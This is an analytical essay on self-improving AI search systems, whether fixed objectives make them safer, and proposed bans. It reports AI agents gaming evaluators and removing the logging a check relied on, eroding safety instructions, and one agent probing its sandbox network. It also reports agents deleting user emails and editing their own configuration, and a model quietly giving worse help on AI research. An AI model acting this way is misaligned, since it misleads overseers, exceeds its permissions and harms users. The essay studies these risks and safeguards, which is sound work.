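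Later work has reduced the resources these searches need. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that a 30-step run raised the score on 50 Polyglot tasks from 16% to 38% in under five hours, using 42 processor-hours and $150 in model fees. One run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an agent decides what to change. In the earlier systems, an agent bases each change on one attempt at one task, usually a failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive.

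Comparing attempts narrows down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose an agent fails two tasks that each depend on five parts of its code, and two of those parts are common to both tasks. If one fault caused both failures, it must be in the two shared parts. In a simplified model of such searches, Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons make an edit more likely to fix a real fault. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, so it would not apply if the two failures had unrelated causes.

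On Polyglot, the method raised the score of an agent using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around the model. The same code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A coding agent's performance can therefore depend heavily on the code around its model. Scores this high also leave so little room for improvement that Polyglot can no longer be used to tell a slightly better agent from a much better one.

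### Rewriting the improver and the model

According to *Hyperagents* (2026), agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the human-written mechanism that generates instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* makes this mechanism editable, so an agent can change how it proposes and applies changes as well as how it does its task. This also lets the method work outside programming, where being good at a task does not necessarily make an agent good at editing code.

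*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a system called Dream-RSI that improves the policies guiding its exploration by replaying its past searches in simulation, but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

Unlike these systems, *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, retrains its language model. Its developers collected programs that solved machine-learning tasks, along with their scores, and trained a model to write more programs like the best ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on the scores of new programs it wrote. The trained model proposes the changes in later searches.

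Training raised the average medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, from 39.4% to 60.6%, with the search program unchanged. On a separate scientific benchmark, the share of tasks on which the system matched the best published result rose from 50% to 70%. These results show that a search can produce data that improve the model it uses. They cover only one generation of improvement, however, and the developers describe the work as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which each upgraded system would have to keep improving the process.

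The training objective is also unusual because people did not write all of it. The developers used 5,758 tasks, and an automated pipeline wrote the scoring code for many of them. For tasks based on raw datasets, the pipeline also set the goal. The scoring was in place before training, and the model could not change it.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Coding agents can learn from automatic tests, but no test suite can measure whether a scientific paper is good. But there are many records of human judgements, such as which papers reviewers accepted. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to evolve evaluators alongside the agents they score. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

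For paper writing, the system works as follows:

1. It freezes one reviewer, which scores every writer until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, it evolves rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of papers with known decisions, called the anchor.
3. At the checkpoint, the reviewer that does best on the anchor takes over. The old one stays if no rival beats it.
4. The system deletes all scores that depended on a replaced reviewer, but keeps the writers and their papers.
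5. The new reviewer scores papers until the next checkpoint.

Step 4 stops the search from comparing writers by two different standards. The anchor limits how much worse the reviewers can become. If Q is a reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, and each measurement of it is off by at most η, then

Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2η

With errors of up to 3 percentage points, for example, a replacement could be at most 6 points less accurate than the reviewer it replaces. This guarantee covers only the papers in the anchor, so a reviewer could do well on them and still misjudge other kinds of papers.

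The system can also change the standard for choosing reviewers. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Each time a reviewer was replaced, they therefore collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, and its decisions matched the human decisions 80% of the time. But the reward applies to all the collected papers, including any that deserved acceptance, so reviewers may partly learn to penalise machine writing instead of poor work.

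The clearest improvement was in coding, where automatic tests also guided the search. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an agent evolved with a changing code reviewer solved 82.1% of the tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the new system's writer, compared with 21.8% of those by a writer from a search of similar cost that used a fixed reviewer. All four preferred the new writer, although one of them came from the same search as that writer. No human reviewers read the papers, so this is weaker evidence that the new writer's papers were better.

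The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the grader from the evolved prover's own search, the averages were 4.03 for the evolved prover and 4.08 for the hand-designed system. The hand-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

The same method can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system put gradually larger obstacles in its path. It then tested whether the reward functions could also teach the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The obstacles seem to have served as stepping stones, like the stumps in POET.

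### The Infinity Machine

Ganesan's Infinity Machine, from October 2026, can edit what Ganesan calls its genome, which contains prompts, tools, notes on what has worked, and the instructions for proposing further changes. It cannot edit its kernel, which contains the evaluators, the budget and the rules for accepting changes.

The system uses the genome to work on research problems, and a separate loop tries to improve the genome. The kernel accepts a new genome only if its scores fall by no more than 0.03 on each of two sets of tasks and it costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.

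The Infinity Machine worked on 14 problems, for about $180 in model fees in total, and produced four results in quantum information that went beyond the published state of the art. One writes a certain quantum state as a sum of ten simpler ones, where the best known method had needed twelve.

The self-improvement loop has so far contributed nothing to these results. It tested one change written by the system, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. These included not repeating failed searches and testing restricted versions of a problem for a minute before committing the budget. With these lessons, the score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other. But the cost was 2.02 times as high, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan considers the gain within the noise and concludes that there is not yet evidence that the system improves itself on these problems.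 Testing one change is also too little to show that the system can't improve itself.

Some changes to the system did seem to help, but Ganesan made them by hand. For example, after several mathematics runs failed, Ganesan rewrote the list of strategies the agents drew from, and the next session produced the ten-term result.

In three further runs, agents also chose the problem and wrote its evaluator. Before each search, the kernel tested the evaluator on cases with known answers, and another agent tried to build invalid solutions that the evaluator would accept. After the search, an agent that had never seen the evaluator checked the result. All three runs matched the published record. In one of them, the evaluator gave worse solutions higher scores, and none of the checks detected the error because they tested whether the evaluator accepted valid solutions, but not whether it ranked them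 correctly.

### Companies with self-improvement as their aim

Recursive Superintelligence launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company's claim that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences. It had published no concrete technical results at launch.

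GV, an investment firm that co-led the funding and has a stake in the company's success, describes a system that would identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV says the first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". The plan goes well beyond the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved its code on benchmarks that people had chosen. The Infinity Machine's reversed score shows one way a system that writes its own benchmarks can go wrong.

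The company's staff have worked on much of the research behind this plan. Jeff Clune, a co-founder, helped develop MAP-Elites, POET, OMNI and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, co-wrote Hughes and colleagues' paper on open-endedness. GV says that four employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, and the paper has no other authors.

The stated aim of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper is to automate the search for better AI safely. Three of its authors were affiliated with Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, when they wrote it. Sakana AI also developed the paper-writing system *The AI Scientist* and ShinkaEvolve, an open alternative to AlphaEvolve that needs fewer attempts. All three systems automate parts of AI research, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent that does the work.

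Narrower searches have so far produced larger practical gains in automated research at leading laboratories. With AlphaEvolve, Google engineers choose a component, such as a matrix routine, and write a test for it. Automated experiments can then do in days what took experts weeks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, algorithms the system had optimised were running across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The Darwin Gödel Machine can choose which part of an agent to change next, but its published gains come from coding benchmarks. Recursive plans to combine that freedom of choice with research on the scale of a large laboratory.

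### What each search can change

The table covers the systems with published results. "Search" here means a single run, because people can always choose a new score for the next run.

| System | Score | Who set it | Can the search change it? | Gain shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A test for each problem | People | No | A new result on an open problem |
| AlphaEvolve | A test for each problem | Usually the user | No | 1% less training time for Gemini; 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
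| Darwin Gödel Machine | Pass rate on coding tasks | People | No | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pass rate on coding tasks, pooled across descendants to choose parents | People | No, but new descendants change an agent's estimated potential | 53.2% to 61.4% on SWE-bench |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Pass rate on coding tasks | People | No | 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot |
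| Frontis-MA1 | A separate measure for each machine-learning task | People and an automated pipeline | No | Average medal rate up from 39.4% to 60.6% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Automatic tests, evolved evaluators, or both | People set the tests and anchors; the search produces the evaluators | Yes, at checkpoints | 82.1% on DeepSWE, against 75.0% with a fixed evaluator |
| Infinity Machine, improving its genome | Scores on two sets of tasks, with a cost limit | Ganesan | No | None; the kernel rejected the only candidate |
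| Infinity Machine, choosing its own problems | A test for the chosen problem | An AI agent | Only before the search for solutions begins | None; three ties with published records |

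## Whether a fixed objective makes a search safer

Most of the systems that improve AI agents raise a score that people chose and the search cannot change. The case for thinking that this makes them safer has four premises:

1. People can inspect a fixed score before the search begins.
2. They can check every result against it.
3. The search has a natural stopping point, because nothing remains to be done once it reaches the best score.
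4. Its products are good only at the task that the score measures.

The first two premises are true of most fixed scores, but they give less protection than they seem to. The other two are often false.

### Reading the score beforehand

People can understand a score perfectly without foreseeing what will satisfy it. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly over land, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains this story and 31 others from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms.

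Correcting a flawed score may only introduce a different flaw. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and first rewarded the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by the part of the body that started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched the winners, they were long poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

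Other searches exploited flaws in the test. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the number of tests they pass. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. People had fixed the scoring rule in advance, but the search could still alter the files the rule depended on.

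Recent systems also exploit flaws in how they are evaluated. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its evaluators, for example when they checked a condition only at separate points although it had to hold everywhere. Ganesan reports that agents in the Infinity Machine gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within one round. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check by removing the logging that the check relied on.

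These cases don't show how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, though they say a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common surprise in their field. Researchers repaired most of the faults once they saw them. A fixed score helps with this because people can work out which rule the candidates exploited, change it and run the search again.

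### Checking results against the score

A candidate can improve on the score while losing something that the score doesn't measure. So and colleagues tested this with agents whose written instructions change over time while the underlying model stays the same. In one task, an agent's notes contained login details for several apps, including some that belonged to another user. Four written safeguards warned against using the other user's details. Either of two safeguards was enough on its own to prevent nearly all misuse, so deleting one made almost no visible difference as long as the other remained.

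The researchers ran 411 improvement loops. In 393 of them, each round included a proposal to delete a safeguard, and an automatic test determined whether the change was kept. One test accepted any version that solved more tasks than its predecessor. In the login experiment, 5 of the 6 agents selected this way ended up unprotected, meaning they caused harm in more than 5% of trials. A stricter test, which required a statistically significant gain, left none of its 6 agents unprotected.

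The stricter test failed when a safeguard really did reduce the score. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one safeguard lower the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks per test, all six agents stayed protected. With 40 tasks, all six lost their protection, because the larger test was sensitive enough to detect that deleting the safeguard raised the success rate.

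Testing for harm directly didn't fully solve the problem either. One agent that had passed such tests misused login details in 2.5% of trials with its original model, but in 57.5% when the researchers switched it to a weaker model, for which its remaining safeguards were not enough.

Because the researchers proposed most of the deletions themselves, these experiments show what a test can miss, but not how often agents discard their safeguards. In 18 further loops, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but it weakened some. When tested one at a time, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

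### Stopping points and narrow tasks

A search for a proof can stop when it finds one. Many other objectives have no maximum that a search can recognise, so people stop the search when the budget runs out. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that attacks a language model, tries different ways of training it to resist, and keeps the safest version that passes checks on its other abilities. The loop ends when no version passes or when it reaches a limit on rounds. People could also limit the rounds in a novelty search, so such a limit doesn't depend on a fixed objective.

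*ReSI* shows that a fixed objective can improve safety. The search procedure and the evaluation stayed the same throughout. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, a kind of attack not used in training, fell from 86% to 31%. The rate against the most resistant frontier model in the comparison was 57%.

A search scored on a narrow test can still produce broad abilities, contrary to the fourth premise. In one experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the search used only Python tasks, but the resulting agent did about as well in other programming languages as an agent evolved on all of them. That transfer is useful and harmless, but dangerous skills can transfer in the same way. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that Anthropic's Mythos model is good at both attacking and defending computer systems. Lermen also cites an experiment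 in which open models became more capable at dangerous chemistry after researchers trained them on a safeguarded model's chemistry answers.

Lermen also argues that automation will favour research that makes AI more capable over research that makes it behave as people intend, because capabilities are easier to score. A test suite can check code, but no comparable test can establish that a model is honest. *ReSI* is a partial counterexample because it improved safety by lowering a measurable attack rate, but resistance to attacks is one of the easier parts of safety to measure.

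### Why dropping the objective might add danger

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the experimenters want, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary search, the reward is a fairly direct translation of what people want, such as rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable, so people have less control over what emerges. For example, an experimenter who hopes to produce intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, as in natural evolution.

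The agents may also come to pursue something other than the reward. Similarly, humans evolved desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, but now satisfy some of those desires while using contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this isn't only a failure, since much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans can pursue ends other than reproduction. They also repeat the standard worry that a very powerful agent devoted to a trivial fixed goal could do enormous damage. They see a tension between control and creativity, because restricting a search enough to make it predictable may also prevent the discoveries that people wanted from it.

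Ecoffet and colleagues rely mainly on analogies, which conflict. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer a species after it has evolved. But the cane toads that people released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and did not solve the intended problem. The researchers propose a more direct experiment. It would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random choices and measure how far they diverge. They did not run this experiment, and they describe the existing evidence as inconclusive.

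Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make three more specific claims in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, since Hughes and colleagues define them partly by novelty. Their goals can drift as the systems change. Small early differences also compound, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or trace its cause. Testing such a system once is not enough, because it may later produce things the test did not cover.

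The first claim follows from the definition, but an unpredictable result need not be harmful. Nobody could have foreseen POET's later obstacle courses, and they could not hurt anyone. Novelty is dangerous only if the search can reach something harmful, which depends on its subject matter and on the tools its agents can use.

Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. One agent deleted a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. These are real examples of unforeseen behaviour and drift, but neither agent was running an open-ended search, and the first was still pursuing its task when it deleted the emails. Sheth and colleagues treat the incidents as early signs of what more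 open-ended agents might do. Neither they nor Ecoffet and colleagues compare the harm done by searches with and without a fixed objective, so the claim that dropping the objective adds danger is still only an argument.

### Finding failures through variety

Some researchers think that open-ended methods could make AI safer, because a varied search finds failures that ordinary optimisation misses. Suppose a search looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and keeps the ten with the highest success rates. All ten might be versions of one role-playing trick that works 90% of the time, while an unrelated trick that works 60% of the time is discarded. Developers could then block the first trick without learning about the second. A search that keeps the best prompt of each kind, as Rainbow Teaming does, would preserve both.

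Sheth and colleagues agree that this benefit is important, but reply that the same exploration can produce failures outside the conditions that people have tested. In *ReSI*, models trained on attacks from several methods became more resistant to a new kind of attack, which is some evidence that variety helps. But the main comparisons are with other ways of training, so they don't show how much the variety contributed.

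Ordinary optimisation can also expose hidden faults. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a ship, and the search almost immediately produced near-perfect scores. The evolved software applied an enormous braking force, which made a number in the simulator overflow to zero, so the aircraft was scored as being under no strain. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's experience led to early work on using evolution to test software.

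### What no automatic test can guarantee

In October 2026, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no computable test can accept every true self-improvement and reject everything else. A computable test is a program that always finishes and answers yes or no. The proof uses a very simple idea of quality. A program has a true score of 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a true score of 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. It then goes as follows:

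1. Suppose that a perfect test V exists. Given a current program p and a proposed replacement q, V accepts q exactly when q has a higher true score than p.
2. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its true score is 0.
3. Write q so that it runs V on p and on q itself. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)
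4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V was wrong to accept it.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V was wrong to reject it.
6. V is wrong either way, so no perfect test exists.

The same argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs are better than others. Letting the test make random choices doesn't help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every case. Keeping the test secret may stop a particular agent from writing q, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates a classical result in computability theory.

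The theorem rules out only a test that both never accepts a bad change and never misses a good one. A test can meet the first condition alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, which requires a proof of improvement, avoids bad changes but misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a test that consults a person.

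The theorem doesn't apply to real benchmarks, because they have time limits and a finite number of candidates. A program can run every candidate up to the limit and accept exactly those that score higher. The construction in step 3 then fails, because q would have to run the entire test inside itself and would run out of time. A fixed benchmark can therefore be perfectly reliable for detecting improvement on that benchmark, and the theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful tests.

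The gap between the benchmark and true quality remains. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that improve on a test at every step while getting worse. With four tasks and a time limit, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly to count | Never solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
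| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both changes pass the test, although each version solves fewer tasks than the one before. No program here refers to the test or tries to fool it. Repeating the test occasionally with a longer limit would reveal the loss. The example proves that such drift is possible but does not show how common it is.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer a search with a fixed objective, because it applies to any fully automatic test, including one that people fixed years in advance. It also rules out the strongest reading of the second premise, that checking results against a fixed score could guarantee they were real improvements.

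### Safeguards for open-ended search

Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should develop safeguards and open-ended systems together, because the right safeguards may depend on the system's design. Most of the proposals also suit searches with fixed objectives, and much of the evidence comes from such searches.

**Isolation.** The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) with a strict time limit on each run. Its developers found no sign of malicious behaviour, so the sandbox was not seriously tested. A single case in *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for studying self-improving AI, is more informative. An agent tried to send an evaluation job to an address inside its own sandbox, where it could have recorded the incoming requests, but the network restrictions blocked it.

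*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite the code and instructions around a model, concludes that read-only access reliably prevents direct tampering with evaluators and logs. Read-only access helps less against unsafe instructions that remain in an agent's memory, and most defences against those only detect the problem afterwards.

The best experimental evidence on protecting safeguards comes from So and colleagues. Making the safety instructions read-only preserved the overlapping safeguards, as did a test that removed each safeguard in turn and checked that the rest still prevented harm. Both methods require people to know which instructions matter for safety.

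Agents in the Infinity Machine see only a public score. When a problem has data that can be hidden from them, a private score decides the result. This makes gaming the score harder, but it doesn't help when the public and private tests are the same. If a change to the system itself raises its score by more than 0.3, the system holds the change until a person has reviewed it. The system has tested only one such self-change and rejected it because of the cost, so there is no evidence yet of how well this rule works.

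An archive records which candidate came from which, so human reviewers can trace where a change began. People have also caught faults that did not show in the scores by looking at the results, as Krcah did with the toppling poles. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, a search for underground rock layouts that fitted seismic data found some with very high scores, but an expert saw at once that they made no geological sense.

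This works when there are few enough results to look at. *Hyperagents* warns that self-improving systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people working full time could read about 100 million words. The estimate assumes that the automated researchers all write quickly and almost without pause, but even a hundredth of that output would be far too much to read. Reviewers would have to rely on samples, or on summaries from another AI system that might be unreliable.

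*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* points out that if people tighten the safety rules during a run, agents already in the archive keep the scores they earned under the looser rules. Unsafe agents can then keep producing offspring until someone tests them again.

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each result may differ from the last. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without the robot ever crashing into a wall. Neither group tested its proposal.

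The benchmark would be hard because most searches detect bad candidates by running them. Lehman and Stanley's minimal criterion prevented robots from breeding if they left the maze, but the program could reject a robot only after it had left. This does almost no harm in a simulation, but a check like this would be a poor safeguard for a search whose candidates could do harm the first time they ran.

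## Whether a fixed-objective exemption draws the line in the right place

A fixed objective gives less protection than it seems to, but a law could still use it as a boundary. Lawmakers who want to stop AI from improving itself have to exempt ordinary engineering, and it sounds easy to check whether people chose the score beforehand. Several proposals to restrict self-improving AI already exist, but most of them use a different boundary.

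### What the proposals would restrict

A Narrow Path, a 2024 plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction, includes the condition "No AIs improving AIs". This would bar AI systems from playing a major part in research that improves AI, but would still allow a coding assistant to correct typos or write trivial functions. The condition applies only to "found systems", which come out of mathematical optimisation, and not to programs that people write themselves.

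Found systems include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, because training a neural network is mathematical optimisation. A critic complained that nobody could tell where a trivial function ends, and gave code for a hyperparameter search as an example of something the plan should allow. The plan's distinction between found systems and written programs doesn't depend on objectives. The plan would presumably permit a random search over learning rates, because people wrote the program, but it might forbid a language model from running the same search for the same score.

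*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI capable of destroying humanity. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so hyperparameter search, the textbook case of a search with a fixed objective, gets no exemption.

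A good reason to count the whole search as one training run is that the developer then can't avoid the limit by dividing the work. Suppose a developer trains 2,000 versions of a model with 10²¹ operations each and keeps the best. No single version comes near either limit, but the whole search uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the maximum.

A separate article of the treaty restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and robots for particular tasks. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These rules depend on a project's purpose and how much computing power it uses.

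In the United States, the most relevant proposal comes from Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI. Later that month he gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act.

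Two accounts of that summary differ by one word. Stan (2026) writes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves *or* change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI capable of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input.

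If the bill says "or", the ban would cover a system that improves itself even if its objective never changes, but if it says "and", the bill would in effect exempt fixed-objective systems. The bill's text would settle this, but Khanna does not appear to have published or introduced it by early December 2026, and Stan had not seen it. On 4 December, IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reported that Khanna wanted a global pause on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for a treaty with China.

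Khanna's own definition doesn't help much in drawing this line. In a television interview described in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he said that the ban concerns "AI that can train itself" and that nobody can build this yet. But the phrase, read literally, covers the 2025 research in *Absolute Zero*, in which a language model wrote its own training tasks and improved by solving them. People still built that system and wrote its reward formula, so Khanna probably means something with less human involvement, and a statute would have to specify how much less.

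Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Both versions are in committee, and Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the legislation as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

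None of these proposals states a fixed-objective exemption. The treaty covers large hyperparameter searches rather than exempting them, and only one second-hand account of Khanna's bill implies such a rule. The exemption is still worth testing, because a drafter who wanted to ban only AI that changes its own objectives would write something very close to it.

### The argument that it exposes the wrong research, or the right research

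The main argument about the exemption has three steps:

1. Open-ended improvement needs search without a fixed objective, because a search that pursues one measure discards the stepping stones it needs or stops once it reaches its goal.
2. The exemption covers only searches with a fixed objective.
3. The exemption therefore leaves exposed the research most likely to produce open-ended improvement.

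Supporters of a ban could accept every step of this argument and welcome its conclusion. They want to stop AI from improving itself beyond human control, and an exemption for the most likely route would defeat that purpose. Some of the field's own claims support their position. Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended algorithms are the fastest way to superhuman AI, and Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million on much the same idea.

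Researchers would see the same result as a drawback. Much of the exposed work involves simulated robots, and some of it could make AI safer by finding failures that ordinary optimisation misses. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. If a rule with an unclear exemption carried a comparable penalty, a cautious university would probably avoid any work near the boundary.

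Researchers have already objected to a much milder limit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said the model would quietly give less effective help with certain requests connected to AI research, a policy it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers to slow down other people's research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protest. But much of the anger was about the secrecy, so the episode is weaker evidence of how researchers would respond to a public rule.

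Both sides may be wrong to assume that open-ended improvement always needs a search without a fixed objective. The maze and Picbreeder experiments show only that a fixed objective can block progress on some problems. AlphaGo kept surprising experts while it pursued a fixed objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code on benchmarks that people had chosen. Keeping weaker agents in its archive let it get past misleading scores, a benefit that the argument attributes to searching without a fixed objective.

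The argument also shifts between two versions of the exemption. The loose version would require people to fix only the scoring rule. The strict version would also require them to fix the tasks, and a result's score could not depend on what the search had already found. Novelty search would qualify only under the loose version, because its scoring formula is fixed but the score it gives a result depends on earlier finds.

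Under the loose version, most open-ended methods are exempt, so the third step is false. Under the strict version, the third step is true of novelty search and POET, but many ordinary systems are no longer exempt either. For example, a chess program that learns by playing against the latest version of itself would not be exempt, because its win rate depends on how good its opponent has become.

### Six cases

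The table applies both versions to six searches. The last column shows whether the results help people or AI systems build better AI, which is what a ban on self-improvement is about.

| Search | Exempt under the loose version? | Exempt under the strict version? | Do the results help to build better AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| MAP-Elites for robot gaits | Yes | Yes, if people choose the features | No |
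| POET | Yes | No | Not directly |
| OMNI with a frozen judge | Yes | No | Not directly |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up model training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that rewrites its own evaluator | No | No | Yes, if the agent works on AI |

The exemption is meant to protect hyperparameter search, and it does. But it applies regardless of which model is being tuned, so it covers a student tuning a model that sorts product reviews as well as a leading laboratory tuning the successor to its best model.

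MAP-Elites for robot gaits is harmless, but the strict version of the exemption covers it only if people choose the features, even though the robot would be no more dangerous if the program chose them. The gait search probably doesn't need an exemption anyway, because a six-legged robot that learns to limp is not an AI system improving itself in the strict sense. It would need one only if the ban used one of the looser descriptions, under which nearly any automated tuning counts. How much harmless work needs protection therefore depends on the wording of both the ban and the exemption.

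POET is the clearest example of harmless work that the strict version doesn't exempt. It invents its own obstacle courses, so people haven't fixed the tasks in advance. But its agents can only walk across two-dimensional terrain, and most can't handle one another's courses.

The same OMNI software could qualify for the exemption or not, depending on which part of it the law calls the objective. Each of its tasks has a test for success, and the judge decides which tasks the agent will practise. A lawyer could argue that the tests are the objective and that the judge merely proposes what to try next, like the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation. OMNI with a fixed list of tasks would then pass even the strict version. Another lawyer could argue that the objective is to find tasks the judge rates as interesting, in which case OMNI would fail.

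The exemption covers AlphaEvolve, whose results feed back into AI development. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a modest gain. Ten such savings in a row would cut training time by slightly less than 10%, far from runaway improvement. But the exemption would still apply if AlphaEvolve had halved training time, because it depends on who wrote the test, not on what the result can do.

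An agent that rewrites its own evaluator doesn't qualify under either version of the exemption, as supporters of a ban would want, but some cases are open to dispute. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its reviewers during a run, choosing the replacements partly by their accuracy on papers whose human verdicts are already known. A developer could call that accuracy the fixed objective and the reviewers parts of the search. An agent with no such outside check would have a harder time qualifying. It would also be more likely to adopt a misleading evaluator, as happened when one of the Infinity Machine's agents wrote one that gave worse solutions higher scores.

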